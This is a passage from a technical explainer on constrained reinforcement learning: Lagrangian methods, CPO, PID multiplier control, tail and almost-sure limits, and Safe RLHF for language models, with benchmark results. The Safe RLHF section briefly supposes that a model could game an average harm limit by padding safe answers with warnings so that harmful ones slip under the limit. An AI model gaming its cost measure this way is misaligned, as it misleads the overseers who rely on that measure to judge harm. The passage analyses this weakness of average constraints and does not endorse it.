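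Suppose a shortcut through a danger zone has a reward advantage of 2 and a cost advantage of 1. At $\lambda = 1$ the combined advantage is 0.5, so the robot takes the shortcut more often. At $\lambda = 3$ the combined advantage is −0.25, so the robot takes the shortcut less often.

In the last step, PPO avoids changing the policy too much at once. If $\rho$ is the new probability of an action divided by its old probability, PPO maximises the average of

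$$\min\bigl(\rho A,\; \text{clip}(\rho,\, 0.8,\, 1.2)\,A\bigr),$$

where "clip" replaces values outside the range by the nearest end of it. Once an action is 20% more likely than before, making it even more likely no longer raises this objective. TRPO-Lagrangian differs only in this step. It uses trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which puts a cap on the average KL divergence between the old and new policies.

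With a learned $\lambda$, the designer doesn't have to search for a fixed penalty. Achiam and colleagues found in 2017 that this search was delicate. They rewarded a simulated four-legged robot for running in a wide circle and penalised it for leaving a narrower safe area. With a penalty of 1 per unit of cost, the robot accumulated massive costs, and with a penalty of 5 it never learned to earn any reward. The designer must still choose a starting value and a step size for $\lambda$. OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, part of the documentation for a library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, warns that results are sensitive to both. Values that are too large may give a low return, and values that are too small may let the robot exceed the cost limit.

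### How Constrained Policy Optimization updates a policy

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, calculates a new multiplier at each update from a local model of how the return and the cost depend on the network's parameters. It doesn't carry the multiplier over from the previous update.

1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes. Estimate the excess cost $c = J_c - d$, the gradient $g$ of the return and the gradient $b$ of the cost. Also estimate a matrix $H$ that measures how much a change in the parameters alters the policy's behaviour.
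2. Find the change in parameters $x$ that solves
$$\max_x\; g^\top x \quad \text{subject to} \quad c + b^\top x \le 0, \qquad \tfrac12\, x^\top H x \le \delta.$$
The constraint on $c + b^\top x$ keeps the predicted cost within the limit. The other constraint defines the trust region, the set of policies close enough to the current one for the predictions to be reasonable.
3. If no change inside the trust region brings the predicted cost within the limit, ignore the reward and take the step that lowers the cost fastest.
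4. Check the proposed step with a more accurate estimate from the same batch, and shorten it if necessary.

Achiam and colleagues prove a bound on how far the cost can overshoot. If the policy step is exact, the new policy satisfies

$$J_c(\pi_{k+1}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\epsilon$ is the largest expected cost advantage, in absolute value, that the new policy has in any state. For typical settings the bound is very loose. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\delta = 0.01$, it comes to about $d + 1400\,\epsilon$. If the cost per step is at most 1, no policy can have a discounted cost above 100, so the bound rules out nothing once $\epsilon$ passes 0.07.

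CPO still did well in its original experiments. On the two simplest robot tasks, it kept the cost almost exactly at the limit, while a primal-dual method often overcorrected or undercorrected. Achiam and colleagues had also added a safety margin to the cost, based on a learned prediction of whether the robot was about to enter an unsafe state.

### The 2019 results

Ray and colleagues scaled each result by what unconstrained PPO achieved on the same task. A return of 1 matches PPO. A violation of 1 means exceeding the limit by as much as PPO does, and a violation of 0 means staying within it. These are the averages over all 18 tasks at the end of training:

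| | Return | Violation | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |

On a task with a cost limit of 25 where unconstrained PPO has an average cost of 125 per episode, CPO's violation of 0.593 would correspond to a cost of about 84, and TRPO-Lagrangian's 0.018 to about 27. The Lagrangian methods therefore came close to the limit, while CPO far exceeded it. Ray and colleagues rank every infeasible policy below every feasible one, so CPO's higher return doesn't count in its favour.

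Under the limit, the Lagrangian methods' average returns were between two thirds and three quarters lower than PPO's. Some of that loss was unavoidable, because PPO earned part of its return by driving through danger zones, and no feasible policy could match it. The rest came from failing to find the best feasible policy. The averages don't show how much each contributed, but the results for Doggo suggest that the learning failure was large. Doggo learned to walk and earned high returns with unconstrained PPO, but scored 0.0 with PPO-Lagrangian and 0.054 with TRPO-Lagrangian. With Point, where moving around is easy, TRPO-Lagrangian kept 0.565 of PPO's return.

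CPO's failure surprised Ray and colleagues, including Joshua Achiam, who had led the work on CPO. They attribute it to approximation errors and infer that Safety Gym is harder than the earlier tasks. CPO predicts a new policy's cost using a linear extrapolation, a finite batch of episodes and the states the old policy visited, each of which can introduce error. They had also left out the learned safety margin, but that probably doesn't fully explain the failure, since CPO had nearly met its limits without the margin in 2017.

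The two approaches also handle repeated errors differently. If CPO underestimates the cost of its steps by a similar amount every time, the cost can stay above the limit indefinitely, because CPO doesn't accumulate past violations from one update to the next. In a Lagrangian method, $\lambda$ keeps rising as long as the measured cost is above the limit, whatever the reason. That accumulation may explain why the simpler method was more reliable, but it also makes the cost oscillate.

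### Why λ overshoots, and how to damp it

The standard update sets $\lambda$ to its starting value plus the step size $\eta$ times the sum of all past excess costs, except that $\lambda$ can't go below zero. Control engineers call this integral control. Because $\lambda$ depends on the whole history, it keeps rising until the cost has come back down to the limit. The penalty is then far too high, so the cost keeps falling. By the time $\lambda$ has come down again, the cost is rising again.

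A made-up example shows the cycle. Suppose each update changes a robot's cost per episode by $10(1-\lambda)$, so the cost holds steady when $\lambda = 1$. The limit is 25, the cost starts at 45, $\lambda$ starts at 1 and $\eta$ is 0.02. The middle row of the table gives the cost under the standard update.

| Number of updates | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 10 | 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
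| Cost, standard update | 45 | 41 | 34 | 25 | 16 | 5 | 25 | 45 |
| Cost, with proportional term | 45 | 31 | 23 | 19 | 18 | 21 | 25 | 25 |

After three updates the cost is at the limit, but $\lambda$ has reached 1.9, so the cost keeps falling to 5. It then climbs back to 45, and the cycle repeats. The bottom row adds 0.05 times the current excess cost to $\lambda$. This extra term is large when the cost is far over the limit and disappears as soon as the excess does, so the cost settles at 25.

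Stooke and colleagues proposed this remedy in 2020, together with a third term that responds to the direction of change. The combination is PID control, short for proportional, integral and derivative, which is one of the most common techniques in engineering:

$$\lambda = \max\bigl(0,\; K_P\,\Delta + K_I\, I + K_D\,\partial\bigr).$$

Here $\Delta = J_c - d$ is the current excess, $I$ is the running sum of past excesses (kept at or above zero), and $\partial$ is the rise in cost since the last update, or zero if the cost fell. The constants $K_P$, $K_I$ and $K_D$ set the strength of each term. The derivative term can raise the multiplier while the cost is still below the limit but climbing, which slows the climb. Setting $K_P$ and $K_D$ to zero recovers the standard Lagrangian method.

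Stooke and colleagues saw oscillation or slow-settling overshoot in most Safety Gym tasks with the standard update. In a button-pressing task with Doggo, the proportional term removed the oscillations at four different cost limits while keeping returns high. A larger step size alone also removed them, but it made $\lambda$ jump between extremes, which lowered the return. The derivative term prevented the remaining overshoot in the same task.

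PID control addresses the delay between a change in cost and the response to it, but not ties between policies at the correct $\lambda$. The delay can cause oscillation even without ties.

### Violations during training

Even a well-damped $\lambda$ can't keep a robot within the limit throughout training. The algorithm can detect an unsafe policy only after the robot has run it for a batch of episodes. The right value of $\lambda$ also changes as the robot improves, as it did for the delivery car. In one of the 2017 experiments, a four-legged robot trained with a primal-dual method stayed roughly within the limit for about 350 updates. Then it learned to run, and the cost rose too quickly for $\lambda$ to keep up.

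Ray and colleagues identify a more basic obstacle. Standard algorithms that neither store past experience nor model their environment have to keep encountering unsafe events, such as collisions, to learn about them. Ray and colleagues therefore consider algorithms with a memory or a learned model especially promising.

More recent work has reduced these violations without eliminating them. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, used active disturbance rejection control to update $\lambda$. Their method lowers the target gradually from the robot's initial cost to the real limit, so that $\lambda$ doesn't have to jump at the start. It also estimates and corrects for any drift in the cost that $\lambda$ doesn't cause. When they used TRPO to train a car to push a box, the cost exceeded the limit during 55% of training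 with the standard update, 45% with PID control and 29% with the new method.

That was the lowest rate in their main comparison. On a racing-car task with TD3, another learning algorithm, the new method lowered the rate only from 75% to 71%. A gradually falling target also permits some violations early in training by design, so it is suitable for simulators or for limiting harms such as motor wear, but not for a robot that could injure someone during that period.

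### Benchmarks since 2019

OmniSafe's *On-Policy Algorithms*, a benchmark of many methods on Safety-Gymnasium, gives a different picture of CPO. Its results include the Goal and Button tasks for Point and Car at both levels, again with a limit of 25. Scaling its average results in the way Ray and colleagues did gives the following for these eight tasks:

| | Return | Violation | Tasks with average cost over the limit |
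|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.16 | 0.05 | 5 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.28 | 0.03 | 6 |
| CPO | 0.27 | 0.16 | 8 |
| PPO with PID control | 0.07 | 0.06 | 6 |
| TRPO with PID control | 0.22 | 0.02 | 4 |
| TRPO with early termination | 0.38 | 0 | 0 |

These figures are rough, and they slightly understate violations because runs under the limit offset runs over it within each task. In 2019, CPO had a violation of about 0.36 with both Point and Car, and returns of 1.0 with Point and 0.8 with Car. In OmniSafe's tests, its violation is less than half as large, but its return is no better than TRPO-Lagrangian's. The two sets of tasks differ slightly, but the comparison suggests that CPO's high returns in 2019 came largely from breaking the limit.

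Early termination ends an episode once the cost reaches the limit. It has the highest return and the lowest constraint violation on these tasks. A simulator can end an episode at any moment, but a real robot needs a reliable and safe way to stop.

The PID variants do no better on return here than the standard ones. PID control also showed less benefit in other comparisons than Stooke and colleagues reported. *Sauté RL*, a 2022 paper on a different approach to safety, reports no significant difference between PID control and TRPO-Lagrangian, even after considerable tuning.

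*Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough recent study, with 2,480 trained policies. It compares the standard update, PID control and the best fixed penalty on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with two cost limits per task and ten seeds. Of the 16 combinations of task and cost limit, the standard update gave the best feasible result in 7, PID control in 6 and the fixed penalty in 2. In the remaining combination, all three exceeded the limit on average. The study used only one PID configuration, without the derivative term, so better tuning might change the count.

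Spoor and colleagues also measured how much return a method loses under tighter limits. When they tightened the limit from 25 to 10 on Point's easier Goal task, the standard method's return fell from 22.8 to 6.6. For a one-legged hopping robot with a limit on its speed violations, the same method's return was about 1,683 whether the limit was 25 or 400. Averages over tasks, like the ones from 2019, hide this variation, so Spoor and colleagues recommend testing every method at several limits.

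Their results also varied widely between seeds. One fixed penalty met a limit of 400 with an average cost of 284, but the standard deviation was 428, so some runs must have been far over the limit. They ask whether designers should train with a stricter limit than they need. That would make violations less likely but would also lower return, and the drop can be large on a task like Point's.

Despite these problems, Lagrangian methods remain the dominant approach among algorithms that don't learn a model of their environment, according to *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025). *GUARD* (2023), another benchmark, also found them the safest overall, while methods derived from CPO tended to sacrifice safety to maintain the return in complex tasks.

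Recent work still focuses on keeping $\lambda$ steady. *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (2026) reports that adding a quadratic penalty, as in the augmented Lagrangian method, makes $\lambda$ less erratic and brings costs under the limit sooner. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies a similar idea to methods that give each state its own multiplier. Oscillation is worse in these methods because the network that produces the multipliers can penalise safe places near a hazard, or lose the penalty it had learned for a hazard that the robot has stopped visiting.

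### Do constraints only move the specification problem?

All these benchmarks treat the cost function as correct, so they don't test the criticism that constraints only move the specification problem from the reward to the cost. Safety Gym's easier Goal tasks, for example, include a vase that the robot can hit at no cost. If the owner of the room values the vase, a policy with zero violations may still break it, and a better way of adjusting $\lambda$ wouldn't help.

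Ray and colleagues took the criticism from research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as their users intend. Much of that research aims to avoid hand-written safety rules, because people who write them tend to leave something out or accidentally reward something harmful. Instead, it uses methods that learn objectives from human data or discourage side effects in general.

They reply that developers can learn costs from human data too, and that prohibitions should be easier to learn and reuse when kept apart from the task. Learning should be easier because algorithms usually need less data when they can use a problem's known structure, such as the division between task and prohibitions, to narrow their search.

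This argument is plausible, but the paper doesn't test it, and Ray and colleagues present it as a conjecture. They wrote every cost function in Safety Gym by hand, so the results can't show whether a separate cost is easier to learn than a single combined reward. The experiments also didn't transfer anything between tasks. Ray and colleagues recommended testing transfer in two ways in future work: changing the safety requirements while keeping the task, and changing the task while keeping the safety requirements. They warn that a robot might forget its safe behaviour when the task changes. The trained policy could therefore fail to transfer even if the cost function transferred perfectly.

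Later evidence on transfer is mixed. The constraints that Anwar and colleagues inferred from demonstrations carried over to robots with different bodies. But Qadri and colleagues showed that a learned constraint can depend on how agile the robot is, which makes it less reusable than a rule against hitting people.

The 2019 experiments support the narrower claim that, when the cost function is right, a designer can set a limit of 25 and usually get a policy whose average cost is close to it, without searching for the right penalty. Measuring cost separately from reward also shows the danger in PPO's policies, which would look successful to anyone who saw only their returns.

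In his doctoral thesis, *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Achiam (2021) defended explicit safety requirements by pointing to the nuclear, chemical and aerospace industries, where engineers identify hazards and write down the conditions that keep them under control. He objected to the view that AI researchers should abandon such methods because AI behaviour is hard to specify. He also cautioned that Safety Gym can't establish whether a real system is safe, because its hazards are crude versions of those in robotics and don't represent the dangers in other fields. Even the best constrained algorithm, he wrote, won't make a question-answering system give reliable medical advice unless someone has first assembled correct medical data and a way to evaluate the answers.

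## What a limit on average cost still permits

In Safety Gym, a policy is feasible if its cost averages at most 25 per episode, however unevenly the cost falls. The delivery car's best feasible policy uses the same freedom when it drives recklessly on 18% of days. Two made-up policies for a robot show how much an average can hide:

- Policy A incurs a cost of 1 in 10% of episodes. It scrapes a door frame now and then.
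- Policy B incurs a cost of 100 in 0.1% of episodes. It almost never touches anything, but once in a thousand episodes it crashes badly.

A and B both have an expected cost of 0.1, so a limit on expected cost either permits both or rules out both. A limit of 5 on the average cost over the worst 1% of episodes permits only A. That average is 1 for A and 10 for B, because a tenth of B's worst episodes are crashes. A limit of 1% on the chance of any cost permits only B, since that chance is 10% for A and 0.1% for B.

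### Definitions of the stricter limits

Let $C$ be the discounted total cost of a single episode, so that $J_c = \mathbb{E}[C]$.

A **chance constraint** limits how often the total exceeds $d$:

$$\mathbb{P}(C > d) \le \delta.$$

*Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2015) recommends the chance constraint for tasks with a well-defined failure, such as hitting an obstacle. The constraint ignores how bad the failure is. If B's crashes cost 10,000 instead of 100, their probability would be the same. The constraint favours B at $d = 0$ but A at $d = 5$, because A's cost never exceeds 5.

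A limit on **conditional value at risk** (CVaR) applies to the average over the worst share $\alpha$ of episodes:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \min_\nu \Bigl\{ \nu + \tfrac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\max(C - \nu,\, 0)\bigr] \Bigr\} \le d.$$

The best $\nu$ is the cost at which the worst share begins. With $\alpha = 1\%$, the best $\nu$ is 1 for A, which gives $1 + 0 = 1$, and 0 for B, which gives $0 + 100 \times 0.1 = 10$. With $\alpha = 10\%$, both policies give 1, so a tail limit separates them only if $\alpha$ is below 10%.

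An **almost-sure constraint** requires the total to stay within the limit with probability 1:

$$\mathbb{P}(C \le d) = 1.$$

A **per-state constraint** applies separately to each state instead of averaging over them. If $J_c(\pi, s)$ is the expected total cost from state $s$ onwards, it requires

$$J_c(\pi, s) \le d \quad \text{for every possible starting state } s.$$

With $d = 0$, the agent must never do anything unsafe. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2022) argue for this strict version in *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, using the example of a car that must keep its distance from other traffic. A safe average distance over the trip is not enough, because a collision can happen in a single time step.

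### Which limits can replace others

Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compare seven formulations. They say that a limit can be converted into another type if some limit of that type permits exactly the same policies. A conservative approximation permits only policies that meet the original limit, but it may rule out some of them.

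Some of the conversions are simple. A limit on expected time in unsafe states is an expected-cost limit with a cost of 1 in those states. A limit on total cost, whether it must hold in expectation or almost surely, converts into limits on the cost of each step, with the remaining budget as the threshold. But the remaining budget depends on the cost the policy has already incurred, so a designer can't set the thresholds in advance.

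A chance constraint on ever entering an unsafe state is hard to handle directly. Wachi and colleagues approximate it using the inequality

$$\mathbb{P}(\text{ever unsafe}) \le \mathbb{E}[\text{number of unsafe steps}].$$

Keeping the expected number of unsafe steps below 0.01 therefore keeps the chance of ever being unsafe below 1%, but this approximation can be much too strict. A robot that spends 50 steps in a danger zone in one episode out of 1,000 has a 0.1% chance of being unsafe, yet its expected number of unsafe steps is 0.05, five times the limit.

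CVaR is not among the seven formulations, but it is easy to relate to them. If the worst share $\alpha$ of episodes averages at most $d$, then so do all episodes together, and at most a share $\alpha$ of them can exceed $d$. A tail limit therefore implies both an expected-cost limit and a chance constraint. In the other direction, the worst episodes can't contain more than all of the cost, so

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(C) \le \frac{\mathbb{E}[C]}{\alpha}.$$

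Keeping the overall average cost below 2.5 is enough to keep the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes below 25. An ordinary Lagrangian method can aim for this tighter limit if the robot can still do its job under it.

### Tails in robot benchmarks

Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, ran each trained policy on Safety-Gymnasium for 100 episodes and averaged the cost of the ten with the highest cost. On the easier Goal task with the Point robot, CPO had an average cost of 19, within the limit of 25, but its worst tenth averaged 139. None of the nine combinations of standard algorithm and navigation task that they tested kept the average of the worst tenth within 25.

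In a box-pushing task, a policy trained with an explicit tail penalty had an average cost of 20 across all episodes and 204 across the worst tenth, so practically all of its cost came from that tenth.

Tetteh and Fleming then trained 38 policies with four kinds of stricter constraint, including tail limits and budget tracking. On the Goal task, stronger penalties pushed the return towards zero, but the worst tenth still averaged more than about 130. The robots gave up most of the task without becoming safe. Tetteh and Fleming suggest this may be because the hazards lie where the robot needs to go, so a penalty that discourages the danger also discourages the task, but their experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

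Results were much better for running robots with a speed limit. The method with the tail penalty kept the worst tenth of episodes within 25 for every seed on three robots, and for four of five seeds on the fourth. Tetteh and Fleming also tested a version that penalised average cost on two of the robots. It succeeded on both, so an explicit tail limit was unnecessary there. They conclude that the tail is controllable when a policy can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and high in return. That conclusion rests on a pattern across eight tasks, mostly with three seeds each, and every success was on a running task.

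Rare events also make tails hard to measure. In a test of 100 episodes, policy B has a 90% chance of having no crashes, in which case its measured average and tail costs are both zero. Some algorithms assume that costs follow a bell curve. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) warns that this assumption can fail when the distribution has a heavy tail or several peaks. Policy B's distribution has both, and a bell curve with the same mean and variance gives an average cost of about 11 for the worst 0.1% of episodes, when the true figure is 100. The same paper notes that two methods that avoid the assumption are less efficient because they need fresh data from the current policy.

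A tail limit is also harder to optimise, because $\max(C - \nu, 0)$ depends on the whole episode's total cost and doesn't split into a sum over steps. Chow and colleagues therefore add the running cost to the state and apply the penalty when the episode ends. Training adjusts the policy, $\nu$ and the Lagrange multiplier together, and their proofs guarantee only a locally optimal policy.

### Tracking the remaining budget

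Almost-sure constraints need a similar addition to the state but no Lagrange multiplier. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, give the agent a budget $z$ that starts at $d$ and shrinks as it incurs costs:

$$z_0 = d, \qquad z_{t+1} = \frac{z_t - c_t}{\gamma}.$$

Dividing by $\gamma$ accounts for discounting. With $d = 3$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, a cost of 1 at the first step leaves $2/0.9 \approx 2.2$, because later costs count for less. Costs are never negative, so a budget that has fallen below zero can't recover. Staying within the limit over the whole episode is therefore the same as keeping $z_t \ge 0$ at every step. The training reward enforces this:

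$$\tilde r_t = \begin{cases} r_t & \text{if } z_t \ge 0, \\ -n & \text{if } z_t < 0, \end{cases}$$

where $n$ is a large penalty. This is an ordinary MDP whose state is the pair $(s, z)$, and any standard algorithm can train on it. The agent can take a risk while it has plenty of budget and avoid the same risk when it has little left.

In theory, the equivalence with the almost-sure constraint requires an infinite $n$. Sootla and colleagues found that raising $n$ from 0 to 100 reduced the number of episodes with unusually high costs, but values of 10,000 and above increased it again. They attribute this increase to numerical problems.

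In one test, Sootla and colleagues trained agents to balance a double pendulum while keeping one pole away from a forbidden angle. CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian met the limit on average by favouring the task from some starting positions and safety from others. The version of TRPO that tracked its remaining budget performed best overall. Without the budget in its state, it became too cautious and left some of the budget unused. They also trained one policy on random budgets between 5 and 100, and it could then follow whichever budget they gave it.

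In Sootla and colleagues' tests on two Safety Gym robots, only a few episodes exceeded the limit with budget tracking, whereas TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO exceeded it regularly. These results seem to conflict with Tetteh and Fleming's, but the tasks were easier because the unsafe region was fixed and the episode ended when the robot reached the goal. Tetteh and Fleming's robots faced a new layout each time.

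The method doesn't prevent violations during training. The follow-up paper *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022) reduces them by adjusting the starting budget as training proceeds. *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (2025) applies the idea to language models, tracking a safety budget as the model writes each answer instead of limiting average harm.

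### What certainty costs

An almost-sure limit may be impossible to meet. The highway agency can keep its average at 3 discounted years of bad road, but it can't guarantee that the actual total will stay within 3. Even if it resurfaces at every opportunity, there is a 1 in 243 chance that the road will be bad in years 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, which already adds up to 3.09 discounted years.

When the limit is achievable, it can still reduce the reward. Jiang, Mai and colleagues, in *Reward Penalties on Augmented States for Solving Richly Constrained RL Effectively*, describe an agent with three routes to its goal. Two of them earn 8 at a cost of 5, and the third earns 3 at a cost of 3. If the cost must never exceed 4, the agent has to take the third route and earns 3. If only the average must stay within 4, it can take a costly route half the time and earn 5.5. (Jiang and colleagues report 4 for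 the average limit, because they use a fixed penalty and make the agent take each route at least 10% of the time.)

McMahan (2025), in *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, also explains that problems with chance or almost-sure constraints, unlike those with expected-cost limits, are NP-hard even with randomised policies. Part of the reason is that the best action can depend on how much of the budget remains. If each of 30 steps may or may not use up a different amount, there can be over a billion possible remaining budgets.

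McMahan's algorithm rounds the amounts to a grid to keep their number manageable. For small models with a fixed number of constraints, it finds a policy in polynomial time that earns at least as much as the best feasible one and exceeds the limits by at most a chosen margin. A neural network can take the remaining budget as one extra input, which adds little computation but does not have this guarantee.

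### A Lagrange multiplier for every state

A single multiplier can't enforce per-state limits. Suppose a robot is equally likely to start beside a hazard, where its expected cost is 0.2, or on open ground, where it is 0. With a limit of 0.1, the average is exactly at the limit, so the usual update leaves $\lambda$ unchanged and the robot stays unsafe beside the hazard. Raising $\lambda$ would help there, but it would also penalise risk on open ground, where the robot already has room to spare. The Lagrangian therefore needs a separate multiplier $\lambda(s)$ for each state:

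$$L(\pi, \lambda) = J_r(\pi) - \mathbb{E}_s\bigl[\lambda(s)\,(J_c(\pi, s) - d)\bigr].$$

In some states, no policy can meet the limit. For example, a fast car just in front of an obstacle will crash whatever it does. The multiplier for such a state would rise forever, so Yu and colleagues cap it at a large value.

A robot with continuous sensor readings has infinitely many states, so a neural network has to produce the multipliers. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* makes two changes to reduce the oscillation that such networks cause. The excess cost from state $s$ is $F(s) = J_c(\pi, s) - d$.

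1. **A quadratic penalty.** The policy pays an extra $\tfrac{\beta}{2}F(s)^2$ when it is over the limit. The price of a little more cost then becomes $\lambda(s) + \beta F(s)$, which rises as soon as the excess does. This immediate response matters because the multiplier network updates only once every 200 steps of policy training.
2. **A target for each multiplier.** Nudging the network's weights to raise $\lambda(s)$ in one state also disturbs the multipliers of other states. The new method instead calculates the value that each sampled state's multiplier should have, $\max(0,\, \lambda(s) + \beta F(s))$, and trains the network to output it.

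For example, if $\lambda(s) = 0.5$, $\beta = 2$ and the excess is 0.2, the penalty weight applied to the policy immediately becomes $0.5 + 2 \times 0.2 = 0.9$, and the network then learns to output 0.9. Training raises $\beta$ by 1% whenever violations remain too large, up to a maximum of 5.

The experiments covered eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with five seeds and 4 million steps per run. They used a limit of 0.1 per state instead of 0 to avoid excessive caution. Averaged over the last tenth of training, the method had the best overall combination of return and cost among eight algorithms. In the button-pressing tasks, the version with a single multiplier greatly exceeded the limit, while PID control and an earlier multiplier network were too cautious. Replacing the calculated targets with the usual weight updates caused more oscillation.

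The evidence that individual states became safer is less direct, because the performance curves show average cost per episode. Maps of the learned multipliers are more informative. As the robot's speed increased, the multipliers rose around obstacles, where it would need more room to brake. The earlier network gave almost every location a high multiplier at high speed.

The paper also proves that the multipliers converge and that any policy the method converges to is optimal. But the proof assumes that the return is concave in the policy, that the cost is convex in the policy, and that the networks can represent the required functions exactly. Neural-network policies don't generally meet these conditions.

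## Safe RLHF: a harm limit for a language model

A language model's starting states are prompts, so a limit for every state would be a limit for every question a user might ask. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2024), the first major attempt to train a language model as a CMDP, began with the even stricter requirement that every response be safe, then settled for a limit on average harm. It sought a model that was both helpful and harmless, but these aims often conflict. A model that refuses every request is harmless but useless. If someone asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed plan follows the instruction better, but a refusal is safer.

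### Separate labels for helpfulness and harm

In ordinary RLHF, annotators give one overall preference between two responses, so each annotator has to decide how to weigh helpfulness against harm. Dai and colleagues had annotators judge the two separately. The annotators first checked each response against 14 categories of harm, such as privacy violation and financial crime, and labelled it safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. They then ranked pairs of responses to the same prompt twice, once by helpfulness and once by harmlessness.

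Annotators found it somewhat easier to judge helpfulness and safety separately than to give a single overall preference. They agreed with each other 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% on overall preference. When the researchers checked samples of the labels, they approved at least 90% of the separate ones but less than 80% of the combined ones.

The helpfulness rankings train a reward model in the usual way. The cost model needs more than rankings, because a ranking can't show where harm begins. Adding 10 to every score leaves all the differences between responses unchanged, but it would turn a limit of 0 into a completely different limit. The cost model $C$ therefore learns from the safety labels too. For a pair in which $y_1$ is more harmful than $y_2$, its loss is

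$$-\log\sigma\bigl(C(y_1)-C(y_2)\bigr) - \log\sigma\bigl(s_1 C(y_1)\bigr) - \log\sigma\bigl(s_2 C(y_2)\bigr),$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, and $s$ is $+1$ for a response labelled harmful and $-1$ for one labelled safe. The first term is small when the more harmful response has the higher score. The other two are small when harmful responses score above zero and safe ones below it.

The label terms can also be read as treating $\sigma(C)$ as the probability that an annotator would call the response harmful. A score of 0 then means even odds, and a score of −3 means about 5%. When Dai and colleagues trained a model on the rankings alone, the sign of its score matched the safety label only 55.4% of the time. With the label terms, the first round's cost model reached 95.6%.

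### From every response to the average

Dai and colleagues first wrote the constraint as $C(y,x) \le 0$ for every prompt $x$ and every response $y$ that the model might give. Reinforcement learning can't easily enforce this, since it only sees a sample of responses, and a language model gives at least a tiny probability to almost any text. They replaced it with

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[C(y,x)\bigr] \le d,$$

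where the average runs over the training prompts and the model's own responses. They set $d$ to 0 in the first round of training and to −3 in the next two. (The paper writes the limit with the opposite sign.)

When the limit applies to the average score, low scores on safe responses can offset high scores on harmful ones. If every safe response scores −5 and every harmful one scores +10, up to a third of responses can be harmful with $d = 0$, and up to 13% with $d = -3$. If harmful responses score only +2, the same limits allow up to 71% and 29%. The scores also have no lower bound, so the model could learn to make its safe responses score −15, perhaps by adding warnings to them. Nearly half of its responses could then score +10, even with $d = -3$.

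The constraint also averages costs across prompts, so low costs on prompts unrelated to safety, which made up about 27% of the first round, can offset high costs on dangerous questions. The value of $d$ therefore doesn't translate into a permitted rate of harm, which must be measured separately. Some later methods replace the average. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), HC-RLHF requires a safety guarantee that holds with high confidence, and RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs.

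### How training adjusts λ

The training loop is close to PPO-Lagrangian, with the two networks supplying the reward and the cost of each answer. Dai and colleagues include the KL penalty in both the reward and the cost, so its weight in the combined advantage stays at $\beta$ for any $\lambda$.

The price step works on the logarithm of the multiplier:

$$\ln\lambda \leftarrow \ln\lambda + \alpha\,\lambda\,(\bar J_c - d),$$

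where $\bar J_c$ is a moving average of recent costs and $\alpha$ is the step size. The logarithm keeps $\lambda$ positive without a cut-off at zero. It also makes the speed of adjustment depend on the current price. With $\alpha = 0.01$ and a cost 2 above the limit, one update raises $\lambda$ from 1 to 1.02 or from 5 to 5.53, but from 0.1 only to 0.1002. A multiplier that has fallen close to zero during a safe period is therefore slow to recover.

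### Three rounds on Alpaca-7B

Dai and colleagues started from their own reproduction of Alpaca-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters that can follow instructions but gives harmful answers readily. They trained it three times in succession and called the results Beaver-v1, v2 and v3. Each round had the same steps:

1. Collect around 5,000 prompts. From the second round on, these included prompts that researchers had written to provoke harmful answers, a practice known as red teaming.
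2. Have the current model write three to six responses per prompt, and have annotators label and rank them.
3. Train a new reward model and a new cost model.
4. Fine-tune the language model with the primal-dual method.

As the model changed, the share of pairs in which both responses were harmful fell from 13,687 of about 31,300 in the first round to 1,973 of 33,300 in the third, even though the prompts by then included red-team attacks.

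On a separate set of evaluation prompts, annotators judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's responses harmful and 2.45% of Beaver-v3's. People and GPT-4 also compared the models' responses in pairs, and the researchers converted the results into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. These are Beaver-v3's gains over Alpaca-7B:

| | Rated by people | Rated by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | +364 | +245 |
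| Harmlessness | +238 | +268 |

By the human ratings, Beaver-v3 would win about 89% of comparisons on helpfulness and 80% on harmlessness.

These gains are large, but Alpaca-7B was easy to improve, and three rounds of fresh human data would probably have helped any method. A fairer test of the separate labels reused the first round's responses, but gave each pair one overall preference and trained with ordinary RLHF. This improved helpfulness noticeably, but improved harmlessness much less than Safe RLHF did.

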